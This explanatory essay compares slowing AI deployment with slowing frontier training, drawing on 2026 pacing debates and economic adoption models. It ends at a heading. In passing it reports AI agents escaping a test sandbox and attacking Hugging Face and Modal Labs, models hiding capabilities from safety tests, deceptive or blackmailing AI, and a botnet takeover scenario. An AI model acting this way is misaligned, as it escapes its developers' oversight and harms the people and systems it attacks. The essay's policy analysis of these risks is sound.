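# Slowing the deployment of AI as an alternative to slowing frontier research

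## The difference between building AI and deploying it

Governments and companies that want artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world more slowly can slow the building of more capable models or slow the spread of existing models into hospitals, vehicles, offices, armies and AI laboratories. Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about building. People easily confuse building with deployment, partly because the same companies do both with the same computers, and partly because "slowdown" can refer to either.

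A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers produce it by training, a long computation that sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behavior. Each later use of the model requires further computation, called inference. Deployment means using the trained model for real tasks, and it often begins inside the company that built the model, well before the public hears of it.

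### From training to diffusion

The Mythos line of models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, illustrates the gap between building AI and deploying it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The first public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, came out in June (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). So for at least two months or so, a working model existed that the general public could not use, and people knew this because Anthropic chose to tell them.

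During research and training, the developer decides nearly everything, including what to build, how large to make it, and when to stop. Apart from a few laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53, developers set their own limits at this stage. METR counted twelve companies that had published policies setting such limits in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In these policies, companies typically name capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and state what they will do when a model reaches one.

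Outsiders see very little of training, and developers sometimes miss a good deal of it too. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), commits his company to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check training processes as well as finished models. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will work. Amodei's precedent is bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing either to drift into jobs at the companies they watch or to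 find themselves outmatched. His objection is to who appoints and pays the evaluators, but evaluators would still need to be inside the company to see how models are trained.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, whether or not it has released the model. The developer alone decides on this use, too. Outsiders get figures on it when a company publishes them. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, Axios reported.

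Release gives people outside the developer access to a model, either through a service that the developer runs or through published weights. The developer normally picks the date, though Axios described the Mythos announcement as pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper. A company that runs a service can watch how customers use the model and cut them off, but it gives up control of every later step if it publishes an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can run and modify.

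Adoption and diffusion come last, and no developer controls them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define adoption as the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion as the wider social process through which its use grows. Release is a poor guide to either. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are old, but the gap between having a tool and working with it is familiar. Factories got little from electric power until their owners rebuilt the factory floor around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Anyone can track diffusion through surveys, purchases and productivity statistics, but only after a delay.

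A handful of companies decide what AI to train, mostly out of sight, while millions of people and firms decide what to adopt, more or less in the open. A government that wants to slow training therefore has only a few companies to regulate, but it has poor information about them. If it wants to slow use instead, it can see much more of what it is regulating but has to reach many more people and firms.

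### Two levers, four policies

Slowing frontier research slows the growth of capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this most exactly, as moderating the date at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Slowing deployment delays or limits the use of existing capability by restricting who may use a model, for which tasks, and how freely it may act without a human's approval. If a government slows only deployment, models keep improving while the work they do stays the same. The unused capability is called a capability overhang, and it could enter use suddenly if the limits failed.

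Either lever can move without the other, which gives four policies: slow research only, slow deployment only, slow both, or slow neither.

The first of these has had the most attention, because of "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, later counted about 1,337. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does the research behind the next AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need more time, that competition stops any one company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody has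 the means to slow everyone together.

Nothing in the text restricts the use of existing models, and many of its supporters want more use. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, wrote that almost everyone signing wanted better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a signatory, agreed that most signers he knew held this view, and said that the slowdown they had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. thezvi quotes both, but these are impressions from inside a small circle, not a survey. By one count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories made up 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though a much larger share of the famous names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the site's 70 public comments, which also differ in their views. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would begin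 with disclosure about training and internal deployment, while Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing could do more harm than good and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned.

The AI Futures Project suggests turning the same preference into a rule. The government would require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, on inference for outside customers. Research would slow because it would have less computing power, and customers would get more. At 100 percent, the rule would amount to a pause in frontier training. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and the investor David Sacks are not obvious allies of the people who signed the July statement, but Anton Leicht notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that both have floated milder versions of this, with more computing power for products and less for research.

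Amodei signed the statement and in September went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies should now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of AI agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

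Amodei says "pacing" "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He also does not propose to hold back the use of AI in medicine or the economy, and the benefits of those uses are his reason for building it.

In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The sequel also describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland (2026),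 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants to slow development, but by more than Amodei does. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that AI's risks arise mainly from its use, support slowing only deployment, with some qualification. They would regulate high-consequence uses as they appear, and they oppose drastic measures premised on superintelligence. But they do not favor delay for its own sake, and they consider it a credible worry that existing rules for high-risk AI are already too burdensome.

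*The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, an opinion piece by Ravi Kumar S (2026), is the nearest thing to a manifesto for slowing neither research nor deployment. But someone can oppose pacing without opposing every rule on how AI is used, and few people would scrap the rules on medical devices. People who hold this position in its pure form are probably rare.

OpenAI came close to slowing both development and deployment in the summer of 2026. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. In August, OpenAI also locked down a new model, Astra, after judging that it had reached a critical level of capability. Neither step was meant to last, and thezvi reported that the company had no interest in an extended pause. Senator Bernie Sanders went further that month, demanding a pause in AI development and reminding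 Anthropic that it had promised in 2023 to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

### Later, narrower or safer

The phrase "slowing deployment" is imprecise, and a medical example from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay helps clarify it. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in working hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows yet when a prediction would be useful.

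A regulator could have delayed the tool for a year, which is slowing in the strict sense because the tool would be used in the same way, only later. It could instead have restricted the tool, perhaps permanently, to certain wards or to giving second opinions. Or it could have let every hospital switch the tool on at once, on condition that staff checked its alerts against their own diagnoses, which would have made deployment safer without changing its date or scope.

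These remedies are not interchangeable. Delaying the sepsis tool by a year would have helped only if someone had spent that year testing it on real patients. This is the argument for staged deployment, in which a developer or regulator expands a system's permitted users, tasks or autonomy in steps, taking each step only if evidence from the last one supports it. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under limits agreed with a regulator, can be the first step.

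In practice, most decisions mainly either delay deployment or make it safer. OpenAI locked Astra down, but thezvi reported that Altman still meant to release it soon, so this was a delay. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, the new curbs included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently. These were meant to make automated trading safer without ending it. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that the agency hold AI companies liable for harm from their products, a proposal that Karpf prefers to Amodei's. Liability sets no release date and bans no use, but a company that fears a large bill may well choose to delay its product and restrict how it is used.

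Leicht draws the same distinction for research. A government could cap the speed of progress without imposing any substantive safety standard, or impose strict standards and let companies that meet them go as fast as they like. Amodei's version of pacing combines the two, since he wants time to align and safeguard models.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model, never releases it, and uses it for AI research. Under the definitions above, this is deployment because the model is doing real work, even though it has not been released and nobody else has adopted it. Laws that apply only from release would not cover this use, and could make it more common. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned, in his comment on the July statement, that rules for public models alone might push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, so that "we may slow access without slowing the frontier".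 Models can also cause harm before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, had escaped from a locked testing environment.

It is less clear whether a limit on such a model counts as a limit on deployment or on research. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed a waiting period under which developers could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. This rule restricts how a model is used, but its purpose is to slow the growth of capability. The simplest solution is to classify a rule by what it forbids and consider its effects separately. The waiting period is then a limit on deployment, although it slows research, and the 70 percent minimum for outside customers is a limit on research that speeds deployment.

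Suppose a company takes a two-year-old model and lets it run commands, spend money and work overnight without approval. The system can now do things it could not do last week, even though nobody has trained a model. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. This change is innovation, and it belongs with deployment because it alters the model's permissions and tools. A rule that applies only when someone trains or releases a model would not cover it.

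A model's capability also depends on its tools. If a pacing rule uses a test score to set a capability threshold, and testers allow new tools, an old model can cross the threshold with no change to its weights. Developers also seldom add tools alone. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, attributes most of the recent gains to post-training (further training after a model's main run) on long tasks. Once a company retrains an old model to make better use of new tools, it has changed the model as well as its tools, and an outsider would have a hard time telling how much of the improvement came from each.

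## The case for controlling use instead of training

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished invention from innovation because they want governments to focus on what comes after invention. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is the fullest case for controlling how people use AI and leaving training mostly alone. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades but remained under human control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the label, presenting AI as a step change because it is the first technology to emulate human thought rather than complement it. Watters (2026) also objects to the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk critical of AI in education.

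The argument does not depend on the label. It has four premises:

1. AI does its good and its harm when people use it, not when a company trains it.
2. Many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society, and people can intervene at each of them.
3. Rules about use can address known harms in a known setting, while rules about training have to guess what future models will be able to do.
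4. Limits on training depend on a single chokepoint, and if it gives way there is little behind it.

### 1. Benefits and harms arise in use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that policymakers can worry less about how fast capabilities grow and more about deployment, because a model doesn't misdiagnose patients or replace clerks until someone uses it. They extend the point to AI that pursues the wrong goal. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws to do so, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

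David Janků disagrees in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. A developer may build a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately in order to study it, and someone may then steal or leak it before any release. Meta's LLaMA model leaked this way. A capable enough model might also recognize a safety test and hide what it can do. Janků therefore wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build.

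A stolen model does no damage until the thief runs it, so in a narrow sense the harm arises in use. But a regulator overseeing AI in hospitals will not restrain the thief, and the last good chance to prevent the damage came before the thief ran the model. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the premise that harm arises in use, because OpenAI was only testing those agents and had not deployed them. The premise holds if testing counts as use, but rules on use would then have to apply inside the laboratories.

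Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the main defenses against a rogue model belong outside it, in the same hardened networks that keep out human attackers. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped no matter who or what was attacking. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead compares AI to nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more measurement does not remove it. If that comparison is right, waiting for research to settle the question is a poor plan.

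### 2. Many steps lie between a capability and its effects

Each stage between a technology's invention and its widespread use has a limit on how fast it can go, and the limits are strict where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 applications that predict whether individuals will do things such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, so that institutions can make decisions about them. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

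Safety explains much of the lag. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to catch errors like the one in Epic's sepsis tool before people rely on the model. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took over two decades because no company could safely put thousands of untested cars on the road to collect data. A game-playing program like AlphaZero, by contrast, can become unbeatable in hours by practicing against itself.

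Delays like these give governments and customers time to act. Among self-driving companies, Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise lost its license after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of this difference, helped by regulators' power to revoke licenses. They admit that social media is a counterexample. A car crash is easy to trace to a company, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected society, and regulators were slow to act.

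More than a billion people now use AI, which makes "decades, not years" sound dated. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI should be compared with smartphones, search and social media, which all took off within years, and that the low estimate of work hours spent using AI came from a survey of American adults that missed use by companies. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, replies that people are taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary, even boring, way. Both could be right, because a billion people can each use a tool lightly. Yet a single product decision can quickly turn light use into heavy use. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically and their use rose dramatically.

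The speed of adoption where mistakes could do serious harm matters more here than the number of users. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that regulators might act too late if such adoption were rapid, but they had seen no examples of it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, with adoption outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If this is right, the steps to adoption still exist but are not slowing it.

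Attackers can skip most of the steps that slow the adoption of AI, since a criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that AI will change the labor market slowly, but not that its dangers will arrive slowly too. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends entirely on whether defenders can keep up.

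### 3. Rules about use can rest on known harms

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng illustrated this premise with electric motors in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but either could power a dangerous medical device or a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. Ng thought a then-recent White House order made a mistake similar to regulating motors by horsepower, because it judged the risk of AI models by the computation used to train them.

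Events soon gave him some support. A California bill, SB 1047, would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from computing for longer when it answered a question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The paper adds that there is no agreement on what to count toward a threshold, such as whether to include computation spent on a failed training run that had to be restarted, or on using one model to generate training data for another.

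Harm also depends on facts that a developer cannot see. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email. A marketing department might send the same request. The email becomes part of a crime only because the fraudster uses other software to gather the victims' details and exploit their stolen passwords.

But Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally critical of rules about use. A model would acquire a tendency to deceive during training, where its users could not detect it, and those users might be the ones it deceived. A rule telling customers how to use an AI responsibly would do little for a customer the AI was blackmailing. Legislators also cannot list in advance the uses of a technology that can do almost anything, so they have to guess as well.

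Legislators who try to regulate the use of AI tend to write very broad rules. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as broad enough to cover a firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a law would have applied to many firms that have no idea how their AI systems work.

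Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They make an exception for transparency rules, which they would apply to developers, and they consider "high-risk" labels for whole industries crude, since an insurer may use AI to decide a claim or merely to read a scanned form. Their best example, Epic's tool, also supports their opponents, because the tool went wrong during development and a hospital could not have discovered the cause by looking at the alerts. A rule about use would have worked much better if it had also required Epic to tell hospitals what went into the model.

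Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company. A law might require any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to have its training, security and internal deployment examined together. Lawmakers would not have to define a dangerous model or a dangerous use, and the law would not be limited to either training or use.

### 4. A limit on training relies on a single chokepoint

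Kapoor and Narayanan use the term nonproliferation, borrowed from nuclear arms control, for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licenses to build models, and bans on open-weight release. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but that governments could more or less enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material to control. Its core techniques are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the system, and a government that had relied on it would have neglected other protections.

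Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their model is software security, where automated tools that anyone could download have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools ended up helping defenders more than attackers, because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

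Narayanan and Kapoor criticize nonproliferation, which differs somewhat from the pacing that Amodei and others propose. Much of their objection is that nonproliferation restricts AI to a favored few, which a speed limit on all frontier developers need not do. But a speed limit would also have the weakness of depending on a small number of companies and chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also see some value in delay, since testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The value of a delay of only a few months depends on what defenders do in that time.

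Spreading the defenses across society creates a different problem, because a general-purpose model falls under no single regulator's remit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government chose to rely on its existing regulators, each overseeing AI in its own field. Ministers knew in 2021 that the regulators might contradict one another or overlap. Doubts grew after the release of ChatGPT, which could give medical, legal and financial advice in one conversation. The government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks, and a new government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier development itself, though it had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. They recommend a dedicated regulator for the most advanced development.

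Agents make the boundaries even harder to draw. Leicht observes in *AI Is Not A Product* that the law can usually hold a user responsible for misusing a product and a developer responsible for a product that fails when used properly. An agent that acts on its own may cause harm that neither the user nor the developer chose.

Resilience also requires governments to pass legislation, spend money and coordinate many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for any of this. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies appeal to people partly because a president can impose them alone. They answer that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking for every future technology anyway. That is probably true, but a hospital remains unprotected until someone pays for its defenses, and in the meantime the fragile chokepoint may be the only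 option available.

### Strict rules on use, or few rules of any kind

The British government favored regulating use before Ng did. Ritchie and colleagues report that a government paper of July 2022 stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The policy of regulating at the point of use went back to 2018. Ng took up the position in late 2023, when several governments were deciding what to do about large models. In *Keep Open Source Free*, he credited the distinction between use and technology to Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, and sided with France and Germany, which had just objected to burdens on model builders in the EU's AI Act. In *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, published that November, Diallo (2023) urged the US government to put the regulation of use first.

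People who call for controlling AI's use instead of its training can want very different laws, distinguished by what they would require before anyone gets hurt.

Some proposals for regulating how AI is used could slow deployment considerably. AI-Radar's *Regolamentare l'uso dell'AI, non i modelli sottostanti* sets out a scheme in which a general chatbot needs little more than transparency and a way to report bad answers. A system that helps people make decisions needs a documented risk assessment, meaningful human oversight, and a record of which model it runs on and how that model performed in tests. In safety-critical work, the operator must test the system rigorously before deployment and monitor it continuously afterward.

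Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz emphasizes liability for misuse. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), he writes that no single law governs how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. Such liability mostly applies after the harm, and much of it already exists. *How should AI be regulated?* goes further, repeating another commentator's question of whether the best AI policy might be no AI policy. Anyone who invokes "regulate use, not development" to defeat a rule on training and then opposes the rules on use is, in effect, also arguing for no AI policy.

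Ng falls between these positions. He wanted safe medical devices, fair lending software, and transparency requirements that grow with the number of people a product reaches, but he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. As an illustration, he multiplied a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI goes rogue by a 1 in 100 chance that other AIs fail to stop it and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means to kill everyone, which gives 1 in 10 million. This result depends on the last two chances staying small once an AI has gone rogue, but an AI able to evade its developers might well be good at overcoming other AIs and gaining those means too. Someone who doubts those numbers could agree with Ng about medical devices and still want limits on training.

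People can support firm rules on AI use without wanting to slow AI down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and work to limit AI adoption. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that trying to preserve the status quo for its own sake blocks progress, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. So the best-known theorists of controlling use would lift some restrictions that a campaign to slow deployment would want to keep.

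### When the extent of use is itself the risk

The harms discussed so far come from something going wrong in a particular use, such as a missed diagnosis or a fraud. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that could happen even if every individual use went well.

The argument begins with why modern societies serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is voting and consumer choice, and the other part is that economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Businesses supply what people want, such as coffee, because people have money to buy it, and they have money mainly because someone needs their work.

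If AI did most of that work, the link would weaken. Wages would no longer be people's main source of income, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep their citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and can ignore the public. Automating the police and army would also remove the human officers who sometimes refuse orders. Attempts to fix one of these problems could worsen another. For example, supporting everyone who had lost a job could make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

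The danger in this story comes from how much of society's work AI does in total. It requires neither a disobedient AI nor a sudden leap in capability. The outcome would be the same even if a regulator approved each hospital's, bank's and ministry's system as accurate and fair, and sector-by-sector rules do not measure AI's total share of the work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening human control of institutions. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

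Reliance on AI can be judged partly by whether people could still take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) judges gradual disempowerment by whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they delegate more. For individuals, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a scale of dependence to real conversations with Claude. At the low end, the person uses AI as one tool among many and manages normally without it. Higher up, the person struggles to function and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. Nobody has an equally simple scale for an institution such as a tax office, but one could ask how long it would keep running with the AI switched off.

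Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies organize, quarrel and push back, and he expects major social conflict over AI before society reaches that point. This is a fair criticism of the forecast but a weaker reason to relax, because limits on AI use are one form that opposition would take, and someone has to propose them.

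Kulveit and colleagues disagree most with Narayanan and Kapoor about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that do not. The experience of self-driving companies supports the first view, and that of social media companies supports the second. The two cases differed because people could trace the harm to a product only with self-driving cars. A slow loss of human influence over government and the economy would be about as hard to trace as a harm can be.

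### Which lever reaches which risk

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* advises policymakers to decide which harm they want to prevent before choosing where to intervene, and warns that the categories overlap. Four common worries lead to quite different choices.

Job loss happens when employers adopt AI, so limits on use address it directly. A pause in training would leave employers free to adopt existing models, so it would protect only the jobs that those models cannot replace. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, goes further and argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

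The case for regulating use is very strong for biased decisions. Whether a system treats borrowers or defendants unfairly depends on the data, the setting and what officials do with its scores. Most of the predictive tools on Narayanan and Kapoor's list were also simple statistical models, which a pause in frontier AI development would not have affected.

It is harder to say whether controlling use or slowing training would better prevent misuse. Criminals do not obey rules on use, so the rules have to bind someone else, such as the service that sells access to a model or the firm that synthesizes DNA. Slower training would delay new methods of attack, but also the tools defenders could use to find their own weaknesses first. Neither approach helps much against misuse unless someone strengthens the defenses in the meantime.

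Whether limiting the use of AI would prevent a loss of control depends on how that loss would happen. If people gradually hand over their institutions to AI, the extent of its use needs limiting, though better models would speed up the handover. If an AI escapes or deceives its developer before release, rules for hospitals and banks come too late, and only limits on training or on the developer's own use can prevent it. Narayanan himself says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. But if Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up the building of its successors, the most important use to control may be AI companies' own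 use of AI to develop new models.

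## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Anyone who wants to control the use of AI has to decide how quickly that use should spread. Three economic models address this question. In each, society must choose how widely to use a beneficial new technology before knowing whether it is also harmful. The models give different answers, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people would discover the harm and whether they could stop using the technology afterward.

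### A disaster that some sectors cannot undo

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the fullest case for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation that harms democracy or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If this happens, which they call a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage year after year. In the main version of the model, this damage is at least as large as everything the sector produces with the technology, so every sector that can return to the old technology does so at once.

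Some sectors cannot stop using AI once they have adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even if it became clear that students were learning less.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely that one is. Suppose people first put the chance at 20 percent, and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, updating the chance with Bayes' rule lowers it to 8.4 percent. It falls by the same amount whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has.

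Acemoglu and Lensman decide whether a sector should switch by comparing what it would gain this year with the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that a disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times everything the sector would lose from then on. Irreversibility is the only reason for delay in this model. If every sector could switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one.

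When sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, the comparison produces a single threshold, L. A sector should adopt the new technology if its damage is below L. Equation 8 in the paper defines the threshold:

(L − α) / (ρ − gₙ) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gₒ)

- L is the damage threshold. Like the damage itself, it is a yearly amount, expressed as a multiple of the new technology's quality.
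- α is how well the new technology suits the sector. When α is 1, a sector's output equals the technology's quality.
- q is the logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming.
- λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives, if one is coming.
- η is the probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back.
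- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value compared with present ones.
- gₙ and gₒ are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies.

The first term on the right is this year's gain from switching, divided by the chance of getting stuck in a disaster this year. It grows as the new technology's advantage over the old one increases and as a disaster comes to seem less likely. The second term is the value of the old technology's future output, which a sector loses if it gets stuck.

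Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the formula with a numerical example. The two technologies start out equally good, and the old one grows 2 percent a year, in line with growth in rich countries. The discount rate is 4 percent, α is 1, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster. Damages range evenly across sectors from one to five times a sector's output. The starting probability of a disaster is 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because lesser disasters count too.

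The new technology grows by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year. These rates come from a 2023 forecast by Chui and colleagues that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth up to 2040.

In year 20, with 2.6 percent growth, the old technology is 0.887 times as good as the new one. The yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster, μλη, is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.0021. The first term on the right is then 0.113 / 0.0021, or about 53.7, and the second is 0.887 / 0.02, or about 44.3. The difference of 9.4, multiplied by ρ − gₙ (0.014), is 0.13, which makes L equal to 1.13. Since damages run evenly from 1 to 5, only about 3 percent of sectors fall below the threshold. The same calculation for other years gives:

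| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Best share of sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption begins slowly and then accelerates. Expected damage is proportional to the chance of a disaster, so a fall from 4 to 2 percent halves it just as a fall from 20 to 10 percent does, and each halving opens a wider band of sectors to adoption than the one before. The table is a poor guide to when adoption will happen, because adoption here means that a whole sector has changed how it produces things, and the 20-year average wait for a disaster is an assumption that nobody has measured.

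### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

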